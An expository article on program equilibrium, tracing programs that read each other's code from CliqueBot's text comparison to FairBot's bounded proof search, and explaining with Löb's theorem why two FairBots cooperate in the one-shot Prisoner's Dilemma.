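# Program equilibrium through bounded proof search: programs that cooperate by proving each other's behaviour

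## One-shot games between programs that read each other's code

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which players submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the others' source code before choosing an action. Two self-interested players who would ordinarily defect against each other can instead submit programs that cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a program that defects. The first such programs, from the 1980s, cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Later ones search for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate, and defect if they find none.

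### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Nearly all of this work uses one small game as its test case. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of its form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Their choices fix the payoffs, with the first player's payoff written first:

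| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An outcome such as (C, D) lists the first player's action first, so there the first player gets 0 and the second gets 3.

If the other player cooperates, defecting (D) yields 3 and cooperating (C) yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. D is better by one unit in both cases, so game theorists say that D strictly dominates C. But as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a player who picks D over C destroys two units of the opponent's payoff to gain one. When both players do so, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

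A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (D, D) is the only one, since from any other outcome at least one player does better by switching to D. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives this as one of three arguments for defecting, along with dominance and the fact that D guarantees at least 1 while C guarantees nothing. Repeating the game a known number of times does not produce cooperation, because every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game still has both players defect in every round. Cooperation can survive when the number of rounds is uncertain, but a one-shot game has no later round in which to reward or punish the other player.

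### Submitting a program in place of an action

In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses an action in an ordinary game, called the base game, instead of choosing the action directly. The notation p(q) means the action that program p outputs after reading the source code of program q. If the players submit p and q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the first player's payoff is u₁(p(q), q(p)), where u₁ is that player's payoff function in the base game.

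The two simplest programs ignore their opponent's code. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. If players could submit only these two, the program game would be the same as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It differs only because players can also submit programs whose action depends on the opponent's code.

The payoffs make sense only if every program produces an action, and writers ensure this in different ways. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, allows only programs without loops, which always stop. Howard limits time or program steps. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, mentions that a program that never stops could be counted as playing a default action, such as D. In the most recent formal treatment, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues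 (2026) require a set of admissible programs in which any program, run on any other, stops and returns an action.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The pair (p, q) is one if, for every program p′ that the first player might submit in place of p,

u₁(p(q), q(p)) ≥ u₁(p′(q), q(p′)),

and the same holds for the second player. On the right-hand side p′ appears twice. In the base game a player who considers switching from C to D holds the other's *action* fixed. Here the player holds the other's *program* fixed, and that program reads the new code and may answer it with a different action. The dominance argument for D assumed that one's own choice leaves the other's action alone, and in a program game this assumption fails.

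Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both players submit DefectBot, neither can gain by submitting something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise is also an equilibrium of the program game, with each player submitting a program that always plays their equilibrium action. So although program games add equilibria, they do not by themselves remove the bad ones.

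### CliqueBot

The simplest program that makes use of the opponent's code compares two texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code, return C
    otherwise, return D
```

The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Critch calls the same program IsMeBot, and Howard called his version MIRROR. When both players submit CliqueBot, both comparisons succeed and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the comparison fails and the remaining CliqueBot plays D, so the deviating player gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Both payoffs are less than 2, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium with outcome (C, C).

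CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects. It cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

Howard worked out how MIRROR would fare in a population of five copies of itself and five copies of a program that always defects, with each program playing every other once. All nine of a defector's opponents defect against it, so it scores 1 point from each, or 9 in all. A MIRROR program scores 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 point from each of the five defectors, or 13 in all. The calculation doesn't depend on programs remembering earlier opponents, so it still models the one-shot game.

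CliqueBot, in the code above, needs access to its own text, but no text can contain a full copy of itself plus anything else. One solution is to give each program its own source code as a second input. Oesterheld notes that this is only a convenience, since a program can also reconstruct its own text, a technique called quining after self-printing programs known as quines. Howard illustrates it in plain English with a text that consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then continues with that passage in quotation marks. Only a copy of the whole text passes this check, so the program can recognise its copies without containing its own full text. Howard also wrote this as a 37-line BASIC program. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938,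 shows that for any computable procedure that takes a source text as one of its inputs, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own source text. The programs that follow can therefore refer to their own source code.

### From Gödel numbers on foreheads to program equilibrium

Howard started from an argument for cooperating that Anatol Rapoport had suggested in 1966. Two completely rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so their real choice is between payoffs of 2 each and 1 each, and both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in 1983 and called such reasoning superrationality. Whether it holds for people is disputed, and Howard preferred to avoid what he called the murky waters of free will and backwards causation. If programs replace the players, the requirement that both reason the same way becomes a requirement that both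 have the same text, which anyone can check.

Howard took the set-up from the economist Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a text) written on their foreheads. Binmore's two-part *Modeling Rational Players* (1987 and 1988) treated rational players as computing machines and suggested that they might exchange Gödel numbers before they play. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore, unlike Howard, rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

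R. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, had already described the copy-checking program in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard learned of the article only as his own paper was going to print, and added a note. Ariel Rubinstein described the same program again in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz named the concept "program equilibrium" in 2004. He was thinking of software agents that act for users on the internet, and his example is two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. His argument starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that other programs can read and compare.

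Economists soon connected this with commitment in general. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper by Kalai and colleagues, groups Tennenholtz's programs with legal contracts, in which each party's commitment depends on the other's. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) dropped the ban on loops and reduced players' payoffs the longer their programs ran. Critch finds the programs in that work about as fragile as CliqueBot.

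Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result of this type, which establishes the payoffs that program equilibria can reach. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since a player facing a defector can always defect too. A combination of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it gives every player at least the minimax value and the players can produce it by some choice of strategies in the base game, randomised independently if need be. The proof generalises CliqueBot. Every player submits the same text, which lists a target strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies that hold the deviator down. If all the texts match, each program plays its own part of the target; if one differs, the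 others punish its owner. The target can be mutual cooperation, or an unequal arrangement in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates three times in four. The first player then expects 1.5 and the second 2.25, and either would get at most 1 by deviating. Folk theorems for repeated games are similar but rely on punishment in later rounds. Here the other programs can punish a deviation within the single round because they detect it before they act.

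### What one added comment does

All these results depend on comparing the programs' texts, which ignores what the programs do. If one copy of CliqueBot has an added comment, which has no effect when the program runs, the two copies defect against each other. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview with Filan, Oesterheld adds that the same happens if one copy has an extra space, or if one programmer writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other writes "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". Two people who can talk beforehand may agree on the exact text, but people who write their programs separately, at different times and for more complicated tasks, are unlikely to write identical ones.

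Howard saw the problem in 1988. Adding spaces to his BASIC program, and changing the stored copy to match, creates a new type that cooperates with its own kind and defects against the original. A population of such programs would split over trivial differences into types that cooperate only with their own kind. Howard added that such splits also happen in the real world.

One partial repair is to give a program a list of other texts with which it will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer must then work out in advance which programs to cooperate with, and that the program plays D against any program not on the list, however cooperative that program is. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ everywhere else. He was partly replying to the complaint that two identical programs are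 one player, so there is no game between them. For the same reason, he described a pair of different programs that each recognise and cooperate with the other but do not recognise themselves. In 2000, Nakayama used a recursion theorem to extend self-recognition to a class of similar programs, which he called kin. All of these methods let a program cooperate with more opponents, but someone still has to specify in advance which opponents qualify.

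Ideally, a program would respond to its opponent's behaviour and ignore how the opponent's code is written. Oesterheld admitted to Filan that this demand for robustness is an intuition that nobody has yet turned into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. It is also unclear what counts as the same behaviour. Filan observed that two versions of CliqueBot that differ only in the order of their if and else branches do behave differently, because each cooperates with copies of itself and not with the other version.

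### Why plain simulation never ends

The obvious way for a program to learn what its opponent will do is to run it. A simulator runs the opponent with the simulator's code as input, then plays whatever action the opponent returns. It plays C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot. It also plays D against CliqueBot, which compares the two programs' texts, finds a difference and plays D.

A program that chooses its action by simulating its opponent never returns an action against a copy of itself. The first program runs the second on the first's code, the simulated second program runs the first on the second's code, and so on without end. Each simulation needs the result of the next, so none of them finishes.

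A step limit stops the regress, but it can make two programs of the same kind defect against each other. Suppose a program simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's action if one appears in that time, and otherwise plays D. When two such programs with the same N meet, neither simulation finishes, because each program needs at least N steps to simulate the other and more to complete its remaining work. Both therefore play D. Howard noted that this produces a hierarchy in which a program can predict those with a smaller N, but no program can predict all the others. Oesterheld later proposed avoiding the regress by stopping the simulation at random and cooperating at that point.

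A program can instead reason about its opponent's code without running it. Suppose the opponent counts from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ and then returns C. No computer will ever finish running it, but anyone who reads the code can see that the loop must end and that the program then returns C. This reasoning can be written as a short proof about the program's output, and another program can search for such proofs.

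### Proofs, their length and the box notation

A formal proof is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The usual rule is modus ponens, which derives "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". Checking whether a text is a proof requires no judgement, so a computer can do it.

Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover addition, multiplication and the step from each number x to the next, written x′, so 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. They also include the principle of induction, under which every number has a property if 0 has it and x′ has it whenever x does. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. They yield 2 + 2 = 4, because 0′′ + 0′′ = (0′′ + 0′)′ = (0′′ + 0)′′ = 0′′′′.

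A theory of numbers can deal with programs because texts can be coded as numbers. If the digit 1 stands for the symbol "0", 2 for the stroke and 3 for the equals sign, the formula 0′ = 0′ has the code 12312. A larger table gives every formula, program and proof its own number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on numbers, and so does following a program's run step by step. Peano arithmetic can express any such calculation, so it contains a sentence that amounts to "this program, given that source code, returns C". One can search for a proof of that sentence in the same way as for a proof about addition.

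S denotes one such system, either Peano arithmetic or an extension of it with further axioms. The length of a proof in S is the number of symbols it takes to write down. Critch counts symbols rather than lines because a three-line proof isn't short if its first line would not fit on any physical computer. He also makes two practical adjustments to the system. S uses binary for numbers, so a million takes 20 symbols instead of the million and one it takes in the stroke notation. S also allows abbreviations, so a long expression that recurs in a proof counts at full length only once.

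Logicians write □p, read "box p", for the sentence inside S which states that some number m encodes a proof of p in S. The bounded box □ₖp is the sentence that p has a proof in S of length at most k. Suppose the shortest proof of p is 400 symbols long. Then □p, □₄₀₀p and □₁₀₀₀p are true, but □₃₉₉p is false. Now let p be the sentence "CooperateBot returns C when it reads DefectBot's code". CooperateBot's only instruction is to return C, so p has a very short proof and □ₖp is true for every k above some modest number. The program FairBotₖ acts on a bounded box of this kind, since it cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates with it.

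Since □p and □ₖp are sentences of arithmetic, they can be parts of longer ones. For instance, □p → p reads "if p has a proof, then p". It is true for every p if S is sound, meaning that everything S proves is true. If S is sound and somebody finds a proof in it that an opponent will return C, then the opponent will return C when it runs. But if we added to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that DefectBot returns C on some input, the enlarged system would still prove that DefectBot returns D there. It would contradict itself, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. A program that searched for proofs in that system, with a large enough budget, could find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates, cooperate in return, and receive the payoff of 0. Duclaux and colleagues therefore assume throughout that S is sound. They have to assume it because Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot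 even prove its own consistency, so whoever submits a proof-searching program must trust the system on other grounds.

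## An agent that searches for a proof of limited length

FairBotₖ takes the opponent's source code as input, and its own code contains a fixed number k, the budget:

```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "opponent, run on FairBot_k's code, returns C"
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof of p in S, return C
    return D
```

Each value of k gives a different program, so FairBot₁₀ and FairBot₁₀₀₀ have different texts and may act differently against the same opponent.

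The idea dates from *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) by Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on the web forum LessWrong as Cousin it. It describes two players that try all proofs up to a set length, looking for a proof that both will return the same value. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the algorithm they named FairBot, which looks for a proof that the opponent returns C. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this algorithm DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

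### One run, step by step

Suppose k is 10,000 and the opponent is CooperateBot. FairBotₖ receives CooperateBot's text and reconstructs its own by quining. It then has to express p in the language of arithmetic, for which Duclaux and colleagues use a fixed formula, Run(x, y, z). The formula means that the program with code number x, run on the text with code number y, halts and outputs z. FairBotₖ replaces x with CooperateBot's code number, y with its own code number and z with the number that stands for C, without running either program.

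FairBotₖ next goes through the candidate proofs. Critch and colleagues use the simplest method, generating every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. A proof checker rejects a string at the first line that breaks the rules of S, and it accepts a proof only if the last line is p, so it also rejects valid proofs of other statements, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The checker is the only function that Critch and colleagues leave unwritten in their sample code, since proof assistants such as HOL and Coq already do this.

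If a string passes, FairBotₖ returns C immediately. If every string fails, it returns D. The order of the strings affects how long the search takes and has no effect on the answer, because FairBotₖ returns C exactly when a proof of length at most k exists somewhere in the list. In the notation of the bounded box, for any opponent q,

FairBotₖ(q) = C if and only if □ₖ[q(FairBotₖ) = C].

### Why every run ends

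S has a finite alphabet, so there are finitely many strings of at most k symbols, and checking each one means reading a text of limited length. The checker never runs the opponent, so the opponent's running time doesn't matter. FairBotₖ therefore halts on every input, and one could compute an upper bound on its number of steps from k and the length of p.

FairBotₖ returns an action even against an opponent that does not halt. Let LoopBot be a program that repeats one instruction forever. A simulator that runs LoopBot never returns an action. FairBotₖ only searches for a proof of the sentence "LoopBot halts and outputs C". The sentence is false, so a sound system has no proof of it. FairBotₖ therefore reaches the end of its list of candidate proofs and returns D. A default rule still has to assign LoopBot an action, but FairBotₖ's action does not depend on that rule.

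FairBotₖ can choose an action even when its opponent's halting depends on a hard mathematical problem. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Suppose an opponent tests the odd numbers one after another and returns C when it finds a perfect one. This opponent halts if an odd perfect number exists and otherwise runs forever. FairBotₖ does not have to settle which is true, because it only tries every text of at most k symbols to see whether any proves that the opponent returns C.

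Gödel (1956) wrote to von Neumann that one can obviously build a machine that decides, for any formula and any number n, whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no machine can decide whether a formula has a proof if the length is unlimited.

A result of D therefore shows only that S has no proof of p within the budget. The opponent may still cooperate, and S may even have a proof of p that is longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues stress that failing to find a proof of a sentence is different from finding a proof of its negation.

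### Without the limit, the last line is never reached

FairBot without a subscript searches through strings of every length. If it tries shorter strings first and p has a proof, it eventually finds the proof and returns C. If p has no proof, the search never ends. The instruction to return D comes after the search, so the program never returns D against anyone. Against DefectBot it runs forever, even though it is obvious from DefectBot's code that D is the right answer.

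A cleverer search would not help. For any program M, we can build an opponent that ignores its input, runs M, and returns C if M halts. If M halts, S can prove that the opponent returns C, because the proof can list each step of M's run. If M never halts, the opponent never returns C, and a sound system cannot prove that it does. So a version of FairBot that always halted, and returned C exactly when a proof of any length exists, could be used to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no program can do.

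Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic. In their framework, FairBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. Defection is defined by the absence of a proof, so no computer has to finish searching for one. They chose formulas because proofs about programs that refer to each other require delicate bounds on proof length. A drawback is that one can construct two formulas whose outcome neither Peano arithmetic nor the stronger systems they use can prove. They also mention FiniteFairBot, a version with a limit on proof length, which is the same as FairBotₖ.

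### Why FairBotₖ is unexploitable

Critch and colleagues prove that FairBotₖ never cooperates while its opponent defects, whatever the opponent and whatever the budget. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that FairBotₖ returns C against some opponent q.
2. Its code returns C only after the checker has accepted a proof, so S proves that q, run on FairBotₖ's code, returns C.
3. S is sound, so q does return C.
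4. The outcome is therefore (C, C), and (C, D) is impossible.

These steps depend on S being sound and the checker having no errors. They hold for any size of k, and q need not be simple, well written or friendly. The same reasoning covers Slepnev's programs. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a later draft on the same forum, points out that a program cannot be exploited either if it returns C only after proving that both actions are equal.

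TrickBot, an opponent designed to cheat, runs the other program on TrickBot's code and does the opposite: it returns D if the other program returns C, and C if the other program returns D. Since FairBotₖ always halts, TrickBot halts against it too. If FairBotₖ returned C, TrickBot would return D, which is the outcome just ruled out. FairBotₖ therefore returns D, and TrickBot returns C. S can prove that TrickBot returns C in this match by writing out the whole run, but the proof must be longer than k symbols, since otherwise FairBotₖ would have found it and returned C.

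TrickBot gets 0 and FairBotₖ gets 3, so FairBotₖ can exploit others even though it is unexploitable. Its only possible outcomes are (C, C), (D, C) and (D, D), which give it 2, 3 and 1 respectively. A player who submits FairBotₖ therefore gets at least 1, the same minimum as with DefectBot.

### Play against DefectBot and CooperateBot

Against DefectBot, p is false, so by soundness it has no proof of any length. FairBotₖ therefore returns D at every budget, and the outcome is always (D, D). There is a very short proof that DefectBot returns D, but FairBotₖ searches only for a proof of p. It has to check every candidate proof within its budget before it defects, even though DefectBot has only one instruction.

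Against CooperateBot, p is true, and the outcome depends on the length limit k. A proof of p ends with p, so it is at least as long as p. If k is less than the length of p, FairBotₖ finds no proof and returns D. The outcome is then (D, C), and CooperateBot gets 0.

To give a sense of scale, Critch and colleagues consider the opposite of this match, in which a program searches for a proof that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few for the proof, while a billion, about 200,000 pages, are more than enough. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write out the full proof by hand. The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is just as simple.

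The sentence p mentions FairBotₖ's code, which contains k, so raising the budget also makes p longer. Duclaux and colleagues show that the proof of p still fits within the budget once k is large enough. S can prove that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBotₖ for every k, and this general proof has some fixed length N. Proving p for a particular k takes only a few more lines containing k, which stays short because S writes numbers in binary. Suppose for illustration that N is 5,000 symbols and that the added lines take 100 symbols plus twice the number of binary digits in k. At k = 6,000, which has 13 binary digits, the proof has 5,126 symbols and fits. At k = 1,000,000, it has 5,140. Because the budget grows much faster than the proof, FairBotₖ always returns C above some threshold, and the outcome is (C, C). Duclaux and colleagues prove that the threshold exists but do not compute it.

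Against CooperateBot, a budget large enough to find the proof lowers FairBotₖ's payoff from 3 to 2, because FairBotₖ then cooperates instead of defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this cooperation as a flaw, because FairBotₖ could defect against CooperateBot without risk.

### How many strings there are

Suppose that S uses 64 symbols and the budget is 1,000 symbols, about a fifth of a page at the rate Critch and colleagues estimate. The number of strings with exactly 1,000 symbols is 64¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸⁰⁶. Including all the shorter strings adds less than 2 per cent.

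A computer that checked 10¹⁸ strings per second could check all strings of up to 14 symbols in a year. Each further symbol multiplies the work by 64. If every one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been such a computer since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10¹¹⁶ strings, a negligible share of the strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Even the proof about CooperateBot may well need more than 1,000 symbols.

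These figures describe trial and error, and a better method might need far fewer steps. Gödel asked von Neumann about this, and thought it quite possible that the number of steps the best machine needs would grow only like n or n², where n is the length of the proof. For n = 1,000, n² is a million. Such a machine, he wrote, could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He also stated that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved this claim and noted its close relation to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A computer can easily check a proof, for example, but finding one may be hard.

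Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for programs that search with the heuristics of real proof software. One reader of *AI cooperation in practice* suggested that the two programs could exchange proofs, so that each would only have to check the other's.

### FairBotₖ against itself

Because FairBotₖ always halts, every match between it and another program that halts has exactly one outcome, even if nobody knows it, just as π has a definite digit in position 10¹⁰⁰⁰. When the search is too long to run, one has to find the outcome by reasoning about the programs from outside. Duclaux and colleagues do this with ordinary mathematical proofs, which they check in Lean, another proof assistant. Critch and colleagues could not derive the outcomes of several matches between programs that search for proofs, although they had the complete code and knew that both programs halt.

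Reasoning from outside is easy when the opponent is DefectBot or CooperateBot, because one can tell whether p is true without considering the search. But when FairBotₖ plays a copy of itself, p is the sentence "FairBotₖ, run on FairBotₖ's code, returns C", which is true only if the search finds a proof of it.

The two copies run the same code on the same input, so they return the same action, and the outcome is (C, C) or (D, D). For very small k it is (D, D), because no proof is short enough. Critch asks what happens when k is extremely large, for example 10¹⁰⁰.

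Both answers seem consistent with the code. If a proof of p exists within the budget, both copies find it and return C, which makes p true. If no such proof exists, both return D, which makes p false, and a false sentence should have no proof. Soundness allows either case, but the copies are deterministic, so only one can actually occur.

Most people answer D. Each copy returns C only after finding a proof that the other returns C, and neither has an instruction to cooperate first, so each seems to wait for the other until the budget runs out. A proof that the second copy cooperates would apparently have to show that the second copy finds a proof that the first cooperates, which would require showing that the first finds a proof about the second, and so on. Such a proof would be infinitely long and could not fit into any budget. Working upwards from smaller budgets does not help either, because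 FairBotₖ's action against its copy does not depend on what FairBot does with a smaller budget.

Critch reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question all got it wrong at first. Most expected the searches to end without finding a proof. Others predicted cooperation for an invalid reason, such as that cooperating is better for the programs. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent predicted D. In 2010, several readers had made the same mistake with Slepnev's one-player version, in which a program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will return 1, and otherwise returns 0. They predicted 0.

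For large enough k, both copies return C. The argument for D wrongly assumes that a proof about the other copy must follow that copy's search step by step, as a simulation would. One can prove, without counting to 10¹⁰⁰, that a loop up to that number ends. Similarly, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives a finite proof that both copies cooperate.

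## Why two such agents cooperate: the argument without a length limit

The argument that two FairBots cooperate is easier to follow if proofs may have any length. FairBot without a subscript cooperates exactly when S has a proof of any length that its opponent cooperates with it. Let c be the sentence "FairBot, run on FairBot's own code, returns C". FairBot's definition makes c equivalent to □c, because each copy cooperates exactly when S proves that the other copy does.

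Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 uses a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof", which a consistent system cannot prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a proof". Such a sentence is true if S proves it and false if S does not, so its wording doesn't seem to settle whether S proves it. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* points out that FairBot's match against itself produces such a sentence. The outcome is (C, C) if S proves the sentence and (D, D) if S does not. Martin Löb answered Henkin's question in 1955.

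### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem holds for every sentence p:

If S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

Henkin's sentence h is equivalent to □h, and S can prove this equivalence. In particular, S proves □h → h, so by the theorem it proves h.

S can prove surprisingly little about its own reliability, even though it can express and check any calculation about its own proofs. If S is sound, □p → p is true for every p. This includes 2 + 2 = 5, because S has no proof of it and the "if" part is therefore false. But by Löb's theorem, S proves □p → p only when it also proves p. If S proved "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5.

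Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. If S proved that 0 = 1 has no proof in S, it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because an implication with a false "if" part is true. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1. Since S also proves that 0 = 1 is false, it would be inconsistent.

At least one of the readers of *AI cooperation in practice* who predicted 0 for Slepnev's one-player program overlooked the difference between what is true and what S can prove. This reader argued that "if a proof exists that the program returns 1, then it returns 1" holds for every program by the definition of a proof, and so could not settle what this program does. The implication does hold for every program if S is sound, but S can prove it only for some programs. S can prove it for Slepnev's program because its code returns 1 when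 the search succeeds.

### The proof, line by line

The proof needs three facts about the box, which logicians call the provability conditions:

- **Checking:** if S proves p, then S proves □p. A proof is a finite text, and S can carry out the calculation that checks it.
- **Joining:** S proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Given a proof of p → q and a proof of p, one can write them one after the other and add q as a last line.
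- **Checking inside S:** S proves □p → □□p. This is the first fact again, but now as a theorem of S.

The third takes the most work. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* omits the full argument, which it estimates would take about a dozen pages.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then p", or □L → p. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence by the same method that lets a program reconstruct its own source code.

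Löb's proof resembles an old joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which the textbook uses to introduce it. The joke starts with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then its "if" part holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence says. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. This is known as Curry's paradox. The sentence L in Löb's proof replaces "is true" with "has a proof".

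In the table, ↔ means "if and only if". S proves every line, given the assumption in line 8.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → p) | how L is built |
| 2 | L → (□L → p) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → p)) | checking, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → p) | joining, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □p) | joining, from line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | checking inside S |
| 7 | □L → □p | lines 5 and 6 |
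| 8 | □p → p | the assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | □L → p | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | checking, from line 10 |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any p and show that a proof of L would give a proof of p. Line 8 then lets us go from "p has a proof" to p, so line 9 is the implication that L is equivalent to. S has therefore proved L, and because that proof exists, p follows from line 9.

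If p is "Santa Claus exists", the argument stops after line 7, because S cannot prove line 8 for that sentence. In the joke version, the corresponding step holds automatically, because if a sentence is true, then what it says is the case.

### FairBot against its copy

When FairBot plays against its copy, S can prove line 8, □c → c. Suppose that c has a proof. Then the condition in FairBot's code holds, so FairBot returns C, and c is true. This argument uses only the definition of FairBot, so S can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, S then proves c. Since S is sound, c is true and both copies cooperate.

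Vladimir Slepnev found this proof. Barasz and colleagues reproduce it in two sentences from his unpublished draft, with his permission.

S can prove □c → c because FairBot cooperates when a proof of c exists, so S does not need a general principle that whatever it proves is true. The same reasoning does not work for DefectBot, which always returns D. Let e be the sentence "DefectBot, run on FairBot's code, returns C". A proof of e would make FairBot cooperate but would not change what DefectBot returns. S therefore cannot prove □e → e, and Löb's theorem does not provide the proof of e that FairBot would need to cooperate.

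The proof also avoids the infinite regress that leads most people to predict (D, D), because no line traces the search of either copy. With c in place of p, L reads "if this sentence has a proof, then FairBot cooperates with its copy". The proof uses FairBot's code only at line 8, and the only fact it uses there is that finding a proof leads to C. Lines 3 and 11 require other proofs in coded form, but those proofs are finite and already complete by the line before.

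So even the version of FairBot that runs as a program with no limit on its search would stop in this match, because it would eventually find the proof of c and return C.

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two agents are the same, and they give a second proof that does not depend on it. Let F and G be two separately written FairBots. Let a be the sentence "F, run on G's code, returns C" and b the sentence "G, run on F's code, returns C". The argument then goes as follows:

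1. From the two programs' code, S proves □b → a and □a → b. If S proves that G cooperates, F cooperates, and the other way round.
2. Combining these, S proves that if □a and □b both hold, then a and b both hold.
3. A proof of "a and b" can be extended to a proof of a and to a proof of b. So S proves that □(a and b) implies both □a and □b.
4. From steps 2 and 3, S proves □(a and b) → (a and b).
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "a and b".

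In this argument, the cooperation of F and G each follows from a proof about the other program, and the two programs can have different texts. The argument does not assume that they return the same action, unlike that of Rapoport and Hofstadter, in which two players in the same position must decide alike.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents cooperation between FairBots as a simple application of Löb's theorem. It adds that the Lean framework of Duclaux and colleagues includes an automated pipeline that writes such proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

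### Why the outcome is not mutual defection

FairBot's code seems to allow (D, D) as readily as (C, C), so we can try the same argument for defection. Let d be the sentence "FairBot, run on FairBot's own code, returns D". To apply Löb's theorem to d, S would have to prove □d → d.

Suppose that d has a proof. FairBot searches only for a proof of c, and it returns D only if c has none. If S is consistent, the proof of d excludes a proof of c, because c and d contradict each other. If S is inconsistent, it proves both, so FairBot finds the proof of c and cooperates. To get from □d to d, S would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. So the argument for defection fails at the step corresponding to line 8.

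Barasz and colleagues attribute the difference to the "positive criterion for action". Both programs cooperate if they find a proof of cooperation and defect otherwise. Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author, explained in the post announcing the paper that a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does too. The same does not hold for defection, because S cannot prove that a search will fail.

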